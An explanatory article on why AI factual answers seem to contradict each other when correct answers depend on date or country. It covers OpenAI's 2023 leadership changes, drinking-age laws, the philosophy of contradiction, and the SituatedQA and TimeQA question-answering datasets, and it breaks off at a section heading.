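# How time and place make AI factual answers appear to contradict each other

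## When two different answers really contradict each other

The correct answer to many factual questions depends on the date or the country. Two AI systems can therefore answer the same question differently, or one system can change its answer from one month to the next, with both answers correct. In other cases, one of the answers is wrong. Telling these cases apart matters to people who check AI systems for errors, because one way to do so is to collect several answers to a question and see whether they agree.

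"Who is the chief executive of OpenAI?" had three different correct answers within a few days of November 2023. On Thursday the 16th, the answer was Sam Altman. On Friday the board dismissed him, and OpenAI (2023) announced that Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, would serve as interim chief executive, "effective immediately". Murati was still the right answer for most of Sunday, as talks about bringing Altman back were continuing at 5 p.m. in California. By that night, an internal message had named Emmett Shear interim chief executive, according to Semafor's *Former Twitch Chief Executive Emmett Shear to become interim CEO at OpenAI* (2023). Late on Tuesday the 21st, the company reported an "agreement in principle" for Altman's return, according to O'Brien's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023).

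It is harder to say who was chief executive on Thursday the 23rd. O'Brien's headline already had Altman back in the post, and *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives Shear's term as 19 to 21 November. But *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO* (Metz, 2023) dates the official reinstatement to Wednesday the 29th. That day, OpenAI published Altman and Taylor's *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, which still describes the return as happening then: "I am returning to OpenAI as CEO." Taken literally, these dates leave the company with no chief executive for about a week. The reported day also depends on where an article was written. The German broadcaster DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) puts Shear's appointment on Monday and Altman's return on Wednesday, probably because a late evening in California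 is already the next morning in Germany.

The answer to "What is the legal drinking age?" depends on the country. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, says it is 21 in all 50 states. In the United Kingdom, nobody under 18 may buy alcohol, according to *The law on alcohol and under 18s* by Drinkaware, a British alcohol charity. So "21" and "18" are both right, each for its own country.

The phrase "drinking age" also covers several different legal ages. According to *Alcohol and young people*, the British government's guidance page, a 16-year-old who is with an adult may drink beer, wine or cider with a meal in a pub but may not buy it, and it is illegal to give alcohol to a child under five. A person could defend 18, 16 or 5 as "the" British drinking age, depending on what the question meant. Drinkaware's *Buying alcohol* notes that the meal exception does not apply in Northern Ireland,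 so the answer for that rule also depends on which part of the United Kingdom the question is about.

The correct answer about the American drinking age also depends on the activity and the date in question. The CDC's *Age 21 Minimum Legal Drinking Age* defines the minimum as the age at which a person can purchase alcohol. The federal statute, *National minimum drinking age* (2011) in the United States Code, withholds part of a state's highway money if people under 21 may lawfully buy alcohol there or possess it in public. Drinking itself is a separate matter, and the FTC notes that some states make exceptions when a parent consents. The CDC also notes that the age varied from state to state before the National Minimum Drinking Age Act of 1984, so an answer other than 21 could be right for an American state in 1980.

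### The same time and the same respect

The standard definition of a contradiction leaves room for differences in time and place. In Book IV of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle states the principle now called non-contradiction, that the same attribute cannot both belong and not belong to the same subject at the same time and in the same respect. One translation of the *Metaphysics* renders his next remark as a warning about objections from quibblers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contradiction renders it as an open invitation to add "all other specifications that might be made". Aristotle does not mention place in that sentence, but it is an obvious specification to add when the subject is a law that applies only within certain borders.

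The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction* describes three versions of the principle that scholars find in Aristotle. They concern things in the world, what a person can believe, and assertions. The third version, that opposite assertions cannot be true at the same time, is the one to apply to a pair of answers. The entry gives the example of a man who is a pitcher and not a pitcher, which is possible if the word means a baseball player the first time and a beer jug the second. In the same way, "the drinking age is 18" and "the drinking age is 16" can both be true if one is about buying alcohol and the other is about drinking it with a meal. Another example is a table that is actually red and potentially not red, which is also not a contradiction. Similarly, Altman on 23 November was at least the prospective chief executive, and calling him that does not deny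 that someone else formally held the office.

*Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (Calvo-Bartolomé, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) starts from the strict definition, under which two contradictory statements cannot both be true. It then adopts a looser one from a 2008 paper by de Marneffe and colleagues, under which two sentences contradict each other if they are "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". The looser definition suits ordinary prose, in which writers leave a great deal unsaid, but it works less well for facts that change. A reader who knows nothing about that week in November will find it extremely unlikely that "OpenAI's chief executive is Murati" and "OpenAI's chief executive is Shear" were both true when written, two days apart. The strict definition is safer here, because applying it requires asking which day each sentence was about.

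### Why "now" and "here" leave a sentence incomplete

Philosophers of language worked on this problem long before people asked computers questions. The German logician Gottlob Frege argued in "The Thought" (1918) that the words of a present-tense sentence do not express a complete thought on their own, because the time of utterance is part of the expression. If someone says something about "today" and wants to say the same thing tomorrow, they have to use "yesterday" instead. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine called a sentence "eternal" if its truth or falsity stays fixed no matter who utters it or when. The usual way to make an eternal sentence is to replace the tense and words like "here" with dates and names. For example, "Shear is the chief executive" becomes nearly eternal when rewritten as "Shear is chief executive of OpenAI at noon, Pacific time, on 20 November 2023", if one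 reads the "is" as having no tense.

David Kaplan's "Demonstratives" (1989) distinguishes the fixed rule for using a word from what the word contributes on a particular occasion. "Here" always refers to the speaker's location, but that location varies. "You have to be 21 to buy a beer here" is true in Chicago and false in London, and the two speakers use the same words with the same linguistic meaning to make different claims.

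Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, build the same thought into a definition for question-answering systems. They do not speak of the answer to a question. They speak of the answer when someone asks it in a given context, and a context is either a date or a geopolitical entity such as a country. For simplicity they treat time and place separately. The drinking age needs both, so it is convenient to write

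A(q, t, p)

for the set of correct answers to question q, on one definite reading, at time t and in place p. If q is "Who is chief executive of OpenAI?" and t is 18 November 2023, the set contains only Murati, and p makes no difference. If q is "What is the minimum age for buying alcohol?" and t is 2023, the set contains 21 when p is the United States and 18 when p is the United Kingdom. A context-dependent question is one for which this set changes with t or p although the wording of q stays the same. The set can also be empty. Zhang and Choi's example is a question about the chief executive of Google before Google existed, and they leave such questions out of their study.

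### When two answers conflict

An answer usually applies to a particular period and place, even if it doesn't state them. The period is its reference time, the country or region is its locale, and together they are its scope. Two different answers contradict each other only if they answer the same reading of the question, their scopes overlap, and the relation in question is single-valued, meaning that it has only one correct value at a given time and place. Otherwise, both answers may be true.

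Before applying the rule, a checker (a person, program or model that judges whether claims are true or in conflict) has to make sure that the answers differ in meaning. "Emmett Shear" and "the former head of Twitch" refer to the same man. Zhang and Choi had a simpler version of this problem when they scored answers by matching text, which treats pairs such as "July 5, 1945" and "5 July 1945" as different.

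Coarse dates make it hard to tell whether two claims overlap in time. Take "Altman was chief executive in 2023" and "Shear was chief executive in 2023". Both are true if "in 2023" means at some point during the year, and both are false if it means throughout the year. A checker cannot tell from the year alone which meaning the writer intended. When a record gives a start and end date for each fact, a checker can look for overlap by comparing the two intervals.

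Whether a relation is single-valued depends partly on the particular case. "Capital of" usually is, though a few countries divide the role between cities. "Chief executive of" was single-valued for OpenAI in 2023, but not for the software company Salesforce when Bret Taylor was its co-chief executive. When a company has two chief executives, answers that name different people can both be correct at the same time.

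"Member of the board of" is not single-valued. One system might name Taylor as a member of OpenAI's new board and another might name Adam D'Angelo, and both would be right. Answers can still conflict when they claim to be complete. OpenAI's announcement of 17 November listed the whole board as Ilya Sutskever, D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, while Altman's later post listed it as Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. The two lists could not both have been right for the same day. Answers also conflict when one denies what the other asserts. "D'Angelo is on the board" and "D'Angelo is not on the board" contradict each other if they have the same scope, however many seats the board has.

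### Three dates behind one answer

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It can answer questions using information stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which it has no training data. Companies often state a cutoff, but the model's answers may reflect a different date. In retrieval, the system searches a collection of documents or the web when a question arrives and gives the model relevant passages before it answers. Zhang and Choi call models that work without such a search "closed book". A consistency check looks for errors by comparing several answers with one another, without needing a known correct answer.

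Every answer involves three dates that people easily confuse. The reference time is the date the claim is about. The asking time is the date someone asked the question. The evidence date is the latest date covered by the information behind the answer. For a closed-book model, the evidence date cannot be later than the knowledge cutoff. With retrieval, it can be much later if the search finds something recent. A question in the present tense normally sets the reference time equal to the asking time, so the two are easy to mix up, but it does not change the evidence date.

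The cases below are invented, but they use the real sequence of events at OpenAI. All dates are in November 2023.

| Question | Asking time | Reference time | Evidence date | Answer | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is chief executive? | 20 | 20 | 20 | Shear | Correct |
| Who is chief executive? | 20 | 20 | 16 | Altman | Stale |
| Who was chief executive on the 16th? | 20 | 16 | 16 | Altman | Correct |
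| Who is chief executive? | 30 | 30 | 20 | Shear | Stale |
| Who is chief executive? | 30 | 30 | 16 | Altman | Correct, by luck |

A stale answer was once true but is given for a later time, when it is false. The second and third rows have the same evidence and the same name in the answer, and only the reference time makes one answer stale and the other correct. In the last row, Altman was formally back by 30 November, so a system whose information stopped before the crisis would get the question right, while a system with newer information would get it wrong. Such reversals are presumably rare, but they show that an answer can be correct even when the evidence behind it is old.

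A checker's verdict also has an evidence date. If the checker's information ended on 16 November, it would wrongly reject "Shear" and wrongly accept "Altman" on the 20th.

### Four results of a comparison

When a checker compares two different answers, there are four results it can reach.

Two answers may also contradict each other. Suppose one system gives the minimum age for buying alcohol in England in 2023 as 18 and another gives it as 16, perhaps from misreading the rule about meals. Both answers interpret the question the same way and refer to the same country and year, and there is only one such age, so at least one must be wrong. Comparing the answers doesn't show which one is wrong, and in other cases both could be wrong.

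Two different answers may be compatible. "Altman" for 16 November and "Murati" for 18 November are both true, and so are 21 for the United States and 18 for the United Kingdom. If the systems had left out the dates and countries, each pair would have looked like a disagreement. A spurious contradiction is a pair of answers that look incompatible but can both be true once each is read with its actual scope.

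One of the two answers may be stale. Suppose two systems are asked on 20 November who holds a post, and one answers Shear while the other, using information four days old, answers Altman. To call the second answer stale, a checker has to know more than the two answers, namely that Altman held the post earlier and no longer held it on the 20th. Calling the answer stale identifies the cause of the error, whether or not the pair is also counted as a contradiction.

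The checker may also be unable to decide from what is recorded, often because the scope is missing. If a log contains only "Altman" and "Shear", with no dates, the two answers could equally well be compatible, or one could be out of date or simply wrong. Recording when each question was asked would usually help a lot. In other cases the scope is clear but the facts are uncertain. Two people could both specify noon in San Francisco on 23 November 2023 and still give different names, and the public announcements of that week would not show who was right.

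## SituatedQA: the same question asked at different times and places

SituatedQA is a collection of questions whose answers depend on when or where someone asks them, with the right answers for several dates or places. Zhang and Choi released it in 2021 and used it to test the question-answering systems of the time. The questions in those tests come from NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions that people typed into Google. Srivastava and Memon (2024) explain in *Towards Robust Evaluation* that NQ-Open keeps only questions with answers of five tokens or fewer (a token is a word or part of a word) and uses English Wikipedia as its source of knowledge.

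### Writing timelines and removing places

In *Datasheet for SITUATEDQA*, Zhang and Choi describe three stages of work done between October 2020 and March 2021 by people they hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the first stage, the workers marked whether the answer to a question depends on time or place. A question counted as dependent if its correct answer differed between two dates or two places.

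Taken literally, this rule makes many questions time-dependent, because most facts eventually change. The datasheet lists "What's the biggest country in Europe excluding Russia?" as depending on neither time nor place. But the usual answer is Ukraine, which has been independent only since 1991, so the annotators must have had a shorter period in mind. They disagreed about borderline questions, and any count of context-dependent questions depends on how they classified those.

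*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) draws the same distinction in a more recent test set. It leaves out questions whose answers change over time, but keeps 28 whose answers will probably stay the same for the foreseeable future. One is about the most populous country in the world. The answer given is India, although the United Nations estimates that it was China until 2023.

In the second stage, workers wrote a short timeline for each time-dependent question, with the current answer, the one before it, and the date each became correct. For "Where were the last Winter Olympic Games held?", the timeline lists Pyeongchang from 2018 and Sochi from 2014. It also shows which answer was correct on any date in between, so the correct answer in 2017 was "Sochi".

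Zhang and Choi then turned the timelines into questions with dates attached, such as "Who was the most recently appointed supreme court justice as of March 25, 2019?" The questions are of three kinds. "Start" questions use the date on which an answer became correct. "Sampled" questions use a random date within the period when an answer was correct. "Static" questions have answers that do not depend on the date, as in "Where is Belize as of 2020?"

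The timelines also have an evidence date and stop in early 2021. One of the datasheet's examples asks who made the most three-point shots in the NBA, and gives Reggie Miller for 2005 and Ray Allen for 2014. Stephen Curry passed Allen in December 2021, a month after the paper appeared in conference proceedings, so Allen is no longer the right answer.

Questions about place needed a different method because existing datasets contained few of them. In their conference talk, Zhang and Choi explain that an annotator who sees "Who is the president?" has no natural country to assume. When an answer depends on time, the annotator can give the one that is correct that day. Earlier datasets often excluded ambiguous questions, including many natural questions about place.

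Zhang and Choi made questions that depend on place by editing ones that named a place. A program deleted the place name, which turned "Who is the president of the US?" into "Who is the president?" If the place was the subject of the sentence, the program replaced it with "we", as in "Where do we rank among the world's largest cities?" It skipped questions that named several places or would have been left with three tokens or fewer. Workers then supplied places and the answer for each. The answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1959 for the United States and 1 October 1996 for Nigeria.

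In the third stage, workers checked the timelines and the place-and-answer pairs, and corrected them where necessary. The sizes below come from the datasheet, where some are rounded.

| | Time | Place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions with a label for dependence | 8,972 | 2,395 |
| Context-dependent NQ-Open questions with answers for other contexts | about 2,400 | about 500 |
| Answers for those other contexts | about 4,000 | about 1,900 |
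| Final examples (a question, a date or place, and an answer) | 12,227 | 5,452 |

The questions about place, such as "Where do we rank among the world's largest cities?", are artificial rather than real Google searches. They test whether a system can use a place name it is given. They are weaker evidence of how it responds when a real person forgets to mention a country, because real questions often contain other clues, such as a local spelling or the name of an office. Newer datasets have also needed artificial questions. For *MAPLE* (2026), researchers prompted a language model to write "intentionally under-specified" questions whose answers differ between locales.

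### How common such questions are

Zhang and Choi estimate that roughly 16.5% of NQ-Open questions have context-dependent answers. This figure appears in the abstract, but the body of the paper does not show how they calculated it. An appendix gives around 15% for Natural Questions, the larger set NQ-Open comes from, and a slide from their talk puts the share of answers there that depend on when someone asked at 20%. A range of 15% to 20% is therefore the safest estimate.

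A newer count is in the same range. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* starts from questions in AmbigNQ, which also draws on NQ-Open, and excludes 321 whose answers change over time, leaving 1,679. If it dropped no others, the share of time-dependent questions is 321 out of 2,000, or 16%. This is a second judgement about much the same pool of Google searches, so it is weak evidence of what people ask an AI system in 2026.

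The estimate covers short factual questions, not long answers, where one paragraph may contain several claims with different dates. It probably understates dependence on place, because most of the questions that would have shown it were already gone when Zhang and Choi began. Still, if about one short question in six has an answer that changes with context, a consistency check that ignores context can raise a false alarm on any of those questions.

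*Answering Ambiguous Open-domain Questions* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) reports a smaller number for AmbigNQ itself, with 13% of a random sample of 100 items ambiguous because of time. For example, "When does the new family guy season come out?" has a different answer for each season. AmbigNQ is the dataset for a task called AmbigQA. To build it, workers were asked to find every plausible answer to 14,042 NQ-Open questions and to rewrite the question for each answer so that only that answer fitted. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had several answers.

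The 13% and the 16.5% probably have different denominators. The 100 items in the sample were probably all ambiguous, since every category is a type of ambiguity and the percentages add up to 121% only because an item can belong to more than one. If so, the 13% applies only to the ambiguous questions, which are about half of NQ-Open, and equals only 6% or 7% of the whole dataset. With a sample of only 100, chance alone could also move the 13% by six or seven points either way.

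The instructions also differed. Min and colleagues wanted answers that were all equally plausible, and a worker who sees "Who is the president of the US?" may well think the current president is the only plausible answer. Zhang and Choi's workers had to consider whether the answer had been different on another date. For questions whose answers depend on the time of writing, Min and colleagues also told workers to cover at most the three most recent events before 1 January 2018, to keep the number of answers manageable.

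### Context dependence and ambiguity

Min and colleagues count dependence on time as a type of ambiguity. Zhang and Choi treat the two separately because the context of a question can resolve its dependence on time but may not resolve its ambiguity. "How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career?" is ambiguous because two American football players, Clay Matthews Jr. and Clay Matthews III, share the name, and knowing the date and country does not reveal which one the person means. "Where were the last Winter Olympic Games held?" has one answer once the date is known, and the person asking usually has no second meaning in mind.

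The distinction affects what a system should do. A system asked about Clay Matthews can ask which one the user means or answer for both, but if the question is about the last Winter Olympics, it can usually just check the date. A checker comparing two old answers about the Olympics needs only the times the questions were asked, which a log can record automatically. Timestamps wouldn't help it work out which Matthews each answer was about.

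Many later researchers have nevertheless treated dependence on time or place as a kind of ambiguity. *Detecting Temporal Ambiguity in Questions* (Piryani and Mozafari, 2024) collects 8,162 questions from existing datasets and treats dependence on time as one of the most common forms of ambiguity. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) lists "Temporal" and "Locale" as types of ambiguity, along with others such as "Identity", for different people or things with the same name. According to its full title, language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions. A model may therefore recognise that the answer depends on the country and still answer for one country without saying which.

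*Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) uses SituatedQA, treating a question without its context as ambiguous and the same question with the context added as clear. Its example is "Who was the president in 1989?", which becomes "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" But Russia had no president until 1991, so the clarified question has no correct answer.

### Answering for a given date or place

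SituatedQA has two tasks. In the first, a system decides whether a question's answer depends on time or place, and is scored on how well its labels match the annotators'. In the second, it answers a question for a given context, which Zhang and Choi added to the question in phrases such as "as of September, 2019" or "in Nigeria".

SituatedQA tested two kinds of system on the second task. The closed-book system used a language model called BART. The retrieval system used a program called DPR to find Wikipedia passages and another component to pick out the answer. Each system was tested first with training only on NQ-Open and then with extra training on SituatedQA data. The score is exact match, the percentage of answers with the same wording as the reference answer, apart from small formatting differences.

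| System | Static | Start | Sampled | Place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed book | 19.5 | 15.7 | 12.4 | 14.5 |
| Closed book, extra training | 26.0 | 18.3 | 16.2 | 16.8 |
| Retrieval | 28.8 | 18.5 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Retrieval, extra training | 39.8 | 24.9 | 17.2 | 26.5 |

The best overall scores were 23.0 for time and 26.5 for place. Zhang and Choi estimate that people would score 57.0 and 34.0.

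The human estimate for place is only 26.5, probably in part because exact match rejects correct answers that are worded differently. Min and colleagues report that even on ordinary NQ-Open test questions, different annotators' answers match only 49.2% of the time. The score therefore doesn't mean that almost three quarters of the answers were false. The best system scored 7.5 points below people on questions about place and 34 points below them on questions about time.

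All four systems did better on start dates than on sampled dates, probably because Wikipedia often mentions the day somebody took office but seldom mentions a random day in the middle of the term. *MRAG* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2024), a later study by a different Zhang, gives the example of asking who was British prime minister on 6 May 2021. A system has to match that question to a passage about 24 July 2019, when Boris Johnson took over, but a search for "May 2021" may find something else.

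After extra training, the closed-book system scored 21.5 on places that are common in the data and 11.7 on rare ones. The retrieval system scored 27.9 and 25.0, so being able to look things up removed most of that gap.

### Right answers for another place

Some of the wrong answers would have been right for another place. Zhang and Choi scored each answer separately against the reference for the requested place and the references for all the annotated places. When the retrieval system received the questions without a place name, 6.1% of its answers were right for the requested place, while 22.6% were right for at least one annotated place.

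| How the answer compares with the references | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Right for the requested place | 6.1% |
| Right only for another annotated place | 16.5% |
| Matches no annotated place | 77.4% |

Almost three quarters of the answers that matched anything (16.5 out of 22.6) therefore belonged to the wrong place. (The 16.5 equals the estimate for NQ-Open only by coincidence.) This is not a fair criticism of the system, because it was not given the requested place. Each test question has about 3.7 annotated places, so a system that always gives the same answer, and is right for one of them, will be right for the requested place about once in 3.7 attempts. Dividing 22.6 by 3.7 gives 6.1, so the low score is what we would expect when the place is left out.

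Adding the place name to the question raised the same system's score from 6.1 to 25.0 without further training. It already had access to many of the right answers but lacked the place name needed to select them.

A checker that marks answers only as right or wrong would count 93.9% of the original answers as wrong. About one in six of those (16.5 out of 93.9) is true of another place the annotators covered, and the actual proportion may be higher because they covered only a few places for each question. Others are false everywhere, and a few may be right but worded differently from the reference. A developer who sees only the total might decide that the system needs better knowledge, when for some of these questions it would be enough to ask which country the person means.

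When a question named no place, the systems tended to answer as if it came from the United States. *Location Not Found* (2026) tests newer models for such defaults in 12 languages. If two systems both default to the United States, their answers will agree, and a consistency check will find nothing wrong even when the person asking lives in Nigeria.

### Newer text without retraining

Zhang and Choi tried to fix stale answers by giving the system newer documents. They replaced the retrieval system's December 2018 copy of Wikipedia with one from February 2021, without retraining the system. They then compared questions whose answers had stayed the same since the NQ-Open data were collected in 2018 ("stable") with questions whose answers had changed ("updated").

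| System and Wikipedia copy | Stable | Updated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval, December 2018 | 27.3 | 7.2 |
| Retrieval, February 2021 | 26.6 | 11.5 |
| Retrieval, February 2021, extra training | 28.1 | 17.2 |

The newer text raised the score on updated questions, but that score was still 15 points below the one for stable questions. Part of the problem was finding the right passage. The retrieved passages contained the correct answer for 35.4% of the updated questions with the old copy of Wikipedia and 60.3% with the new one. Even with the new copy, the system gave the correct answer only 11.5% of the time.

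The system gave the correct answer about a fifth as often as it retrieved it, both before the change (7.2 out of 35.4) and after it (11.5 out of 60.3). Better retrieval therefore seems to account for nearly the whole gain, while the part that reads the passages got no better at choosing the new answer. This comparison is rough because a passage can contain the right name or number by accident, a weakness of the measure that Zhang, Xue and colleagues also point out. A passage about a change of office also often names both the old holder and the new one, so a system that retrieves it must still choose between them.

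A checker therefore can't rely on the date of the documents as the evidence date for the answer. A log could accurately record that a system searched a copy of Wikipedia from February 2021, even though the system's answer had been out of date since 2019. The log would also need to record which passage supported the answer and what date that passage referred to.

Extra training on SituatedQA raised the score on updated questions to 17.2, with no loss on stable questions. For the closed-book system, which had no new text to draw on, the same training raised the score on updated questions only from 5.3 to 6.7.

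### How newer models do on these questions

Newer models score much higher on questions derived from SituatedQA than models did in 2021, though the numbers are not directly comparable. For *MRAG*, annotators selected SituatedQA questions that Wikipedia could support and reworded them to make the dates harder to match. Without retrieval, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored 54.2 by exact match. Meta's Llama 3.1-70B scored 59.0 when it answered directly and 69.0 when it reasoned step by step first. The best result, 72.2, came from the same Llama model with the paper's own retrieval method.

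The selection probably made the questions easier and the rewording made them harder, so it is difficult to tell how much of the rise from 23.0 comes from better models. The questions also cover only events from before the models' knowledge cutoffs, which leaves out the later changes that make answers stale. These models were already two years old by 2026. Published SituatedQA scores for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find, and the old gap between systems and people is not a reliable basis for predicting how those newer models would score.

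Every dated question in SituatedQA uses a phrase like "as of 2014", so a search program can do well by looking for passages that contain the same date. When Zhang, Xue and colleagues changed the dates in ways that left the answers the same, the share of questions for which a strong search program's first passage contained the answer fell from 85.8% to 54.7%. One question asked which two teammates had hit the most home runs in a season as of 1988. The record dated from 1961, but the program chose a passage about a father and son that mentioned 1988.

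Other tests suggest that newer models handle dates with only partial success. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a statement with the correct date than to the same statement with a wrong one. The five best of 18 models did so in 72% to 83% of cases. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025), models could answer questions in their original form but struggled with some versions that removed the date, moved it within the sentence or changed the year. A system that answers one wording correctly may therefore contradict itself on another. If both wordings ask about the same time, the contradiction is a real error.

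Because SituatedQA never varies time and place together, a system could do well on each half of the dataset and still combine the right year with the wrong country. In *Around the World in 24 Hours*, Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025) tested eight open chat models on combinations of the two. Most did well on tasks that needed only knowledge about time, but the models performed poorly when they had to connect that knowledge with geography. Adding the geographical facts to the prompt improved the results.

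## TimeQA: facts as intervals on a timeline

TimeQA, another dataset from 2021, began with facts that already had dates, whereas SituatedQA began with questions people had typed into Google, usually without a date. In *A Dataset for Answering Time-Sensitive Questions*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2021) collected facts that change over time, worked out when each one held, and wrote questions that state a date, such as "Which team did Lebron James play for in 2007?"

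### From Wikidata to dated questions

The facts came from Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit. A Wikidata fact links a subject to a value through a relation, as in "LeBron James, member of sports team, Miami Heat". Editors can add qualifiers, which are extra details such as dates. Chen and colleagues looked for three Wikidata qualifiers: start time (P580), end time (P582) and point in time (P585). They left out numerical facts, such as the population of a county, because Wikipedia's text rarely mentions them. This gave them about 150,000 timelines. Each timeline covers one subject and one relation, and each of its segments gives a value and the dates between which it held.

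A program then searched the subject's Wikipedia article for each value. It accepted a link to the value, an exact match of the name or a close enough match in wording. If it found none of these, it marked the segment as unanswerable. The researchers dropped any timeline with more than half its segments unanswerable. They also removed some timelines for relations such as "play for", which dominated the data, leaving about 5,500.

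Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk checked these timelines against the articles and revised about 41.6% of the segments. Some revisions corrected a wrong value, but others removed a value because the article did not say when it held, or restored one that the program had missed because the article used another name, so the figure is not an error rate for Wikidata. Wikidata's dates still need checking, however. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a newer test built on the same database, found the dates for athletes often inaccurate, especially for footballers on loan, and replaced them with career records from the sports site Sofascore.

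The final set has 5,060 timelines with an average of four segments each. Chen and colleagues used templates to turn them into two sets of about 20,000 questions. The easy questions use dates on which a segment starts or ends, and the hard ones use dates inside a segment. This is much like SituatedQA's split between "start" and "sampled" questions. For example, an article that gives "Cleveland Cavaliers (2003–2010)" contains the answer to a hard question about 2007 without mentioning that year.

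Every TimeQA question has a date, and its answer must be able to change with that date. Real questions are seldom like this. Chen and colleagues found a time phrase in fewer than 5% of the questions in Natural Questions, while Zhang and Choi estimated that 15% to 20% have context-dependent answers. People apparently leave the date out of most questions that need one. TimeQA therefore tests whether a system can use a date, but provides little evidence of how it behaves without one. The version reworded by workers has the same limitation because it keeps the dates. One system's score on the hard set fell from 42.4% to 36.5% when it was given the reworded questions.

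### The interval test

Write each answer as a value v that holds from a start date a up to an end date b. The end date itself belongs to the next interval, so that a handover day counts only once. Suppose two answers give different values for the same subject and the same single-valued relation. They conflict when

max(a₁, a₂) < min(b₁, b₂)

The intervals of two answers overlap when the later start date comes before the earlier end date, so that there is a time both answers cover. If place matters, the locales must overlap as well. This test uses the dates given in each answer, whether or not they are correct.

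LeBron James's career in the NBA, the American basketball league, is a convenient example.

| Team | Years |
| --- | --- |
| Cleveland Cavaliers | 2003–2010 |
| Miami Heat | 2010–2014 |
| Cleveland Cavaliers | 2014–2018 |
| Los Angeles Lakers | 2018–2026 |
| Philadelphia 76ers | 2026–present |

Suppose one system answers "Cleveland, from 2003 until the move in July 2010" and another answers "Miami, from that move until July 2014". The second interval starts at the moment the first ends, so they do not overlap and both answers can be true. If the second system had dated the start in Miami to 2009, the intervals would overlap and at least one answer would have to be wrong. Answers whose intervals do not overlap can still be false, as "Boston, 2003 to 2010" and "Chicago, 2010 to 2014" both are.

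James played for Cleveland twice, so "Cleveland" needs two intervals. A checker that merged them into 2003–2018 would find a false conflict with his years in Miami. Some newer benchmarks avoid such cases. TimeStress, the dataset behind *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, excludes facts that were true in two separate periods, and EvolveBench does not use phrases like "when Donald Trump was the president" to indicate a date.

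### "In 2010" and other coarse dates

"Which team did James play for in 2010?" has two correct answers, Cleveland until July and Miami afterwards. In TimeStress, a date is correct for a fact if it lies entirely within the fact's interval, incorrect if it lies entirely outside, and transitional if it lies partly inside. The year 2010 is transitional for both teams, while March 2010 is correct for Cleveland and incorrect for Miami.

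The result also depends on whether an answer is meant to cover all of the period or only part of it, as with OpenAI's chief executives in 2023.

| First answer | Second answer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cleveland, March 2010 | Miami, November 2010 | Compatible |
| Cleveland, at some point in 2010 | Miami, at some point in 2010 | Compatible |
| Cleveland, all of 2010 | Miami, all of 2010 | Contradictory, and both false |
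| Cleveland, March 2010 | Miami, March 2010 | Contradictory, and Miami is false |

Researchers can overlook this when they mark answers. In *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models*, Wallat, Jatowt and Anand (2024) list as an error a model's answer that Tom Brady played for the New England Patriots in 2020. They give the Tampa Bay Buccaneers as the correct answer. But Brady played his last game for the Patriots on 4 January 2020, so both answers are correct for part of the year.

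TimeQA's annotation rules let workers accept a segment's dates if the article stated them or gave a longer period that contained them. Workers could also accept a coarser date, so an article mentioning 2018 supports a question about June 2018. This would give the wrong team for James, because an article with "Lakers, 2018–" would support "Lakers" for June 2018, when he was still in Cleveland.

Another rule let workers calculate a missing date. In one example, a person who went to university in 1987 graduated in 1991. This assumes a four-year degree, which is usual in the United States, but most degrees in England take three years. When no rule applied, workers recorded the dates as unknown, and Chen and colleagues used those facts to write questions with no answer.

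### Missing end dates, gaps and several values at once

Articles often report when something began but not when it ended. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a player joins team A in 2017 and signs with team B in 2019, so a reader infers that the player left team A in 2019. This inference is correct if the player can have only one team at a time and there was no gap between the two.

James's move to Philadelphia shows how a gap can arise. Before free agency, when players can sign with new teams, his agent announced that he would leave the Lakers. PhillyVoice's *LeBron James, the NBA's all-time leading scorer, is signing with the Sixers* (2026) reported the new deal on 24 July, and The Source's *LeBron James Officially Signs With Philadelphia 76ers* (2026) reported the official signing on 28 July. According to CBS News' *LeBron James signs with Sixers as Philadelphia loads up*, he was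 joining for the 2026–27 season, which gives a third possible starting point. For mid-July 2026, the best answer may be that he had no team, which a timeline that records only years cannot show.

A 2025 article that lists James's team as "Lakers, 2018–present" was correct when written. A checker that treats "present" as open-ended will find a conflict with "76ers, August 2026", but one that ends the interval at the article's evidence date will not. A system that answers "Lakers" when asked in August 2026 for James's current team gives a stale answer that does conflict with "76ers", because the answer applies to that month.

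In TimeQA, 80% of segments have exactly one value, 12% are unanswerable and about 7% have several values. James had two teams in the summer of 2024, because he was under contract to the Lakers and played for the United States at the Olympics. TimeQA gives full marks for any one of the listed answers, so two systems can name different teams and both score as correct. A checker that assumed a player has only one team at a time would report a conflict between those answers.

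The interval test can also miss an error. PhillyVoice described James as 41 on 24 July 2026, and The Source described him as 40 four days later. The test finds no conflict because the two dates do not overlap, but a person's age cannot go down. James was born on 30 December 1984, so "40" had been out of date for about seven months. To catch this, a checker needs a rule for how ages change as well as the dates each claim applies to.

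### How well models connect facts with dates

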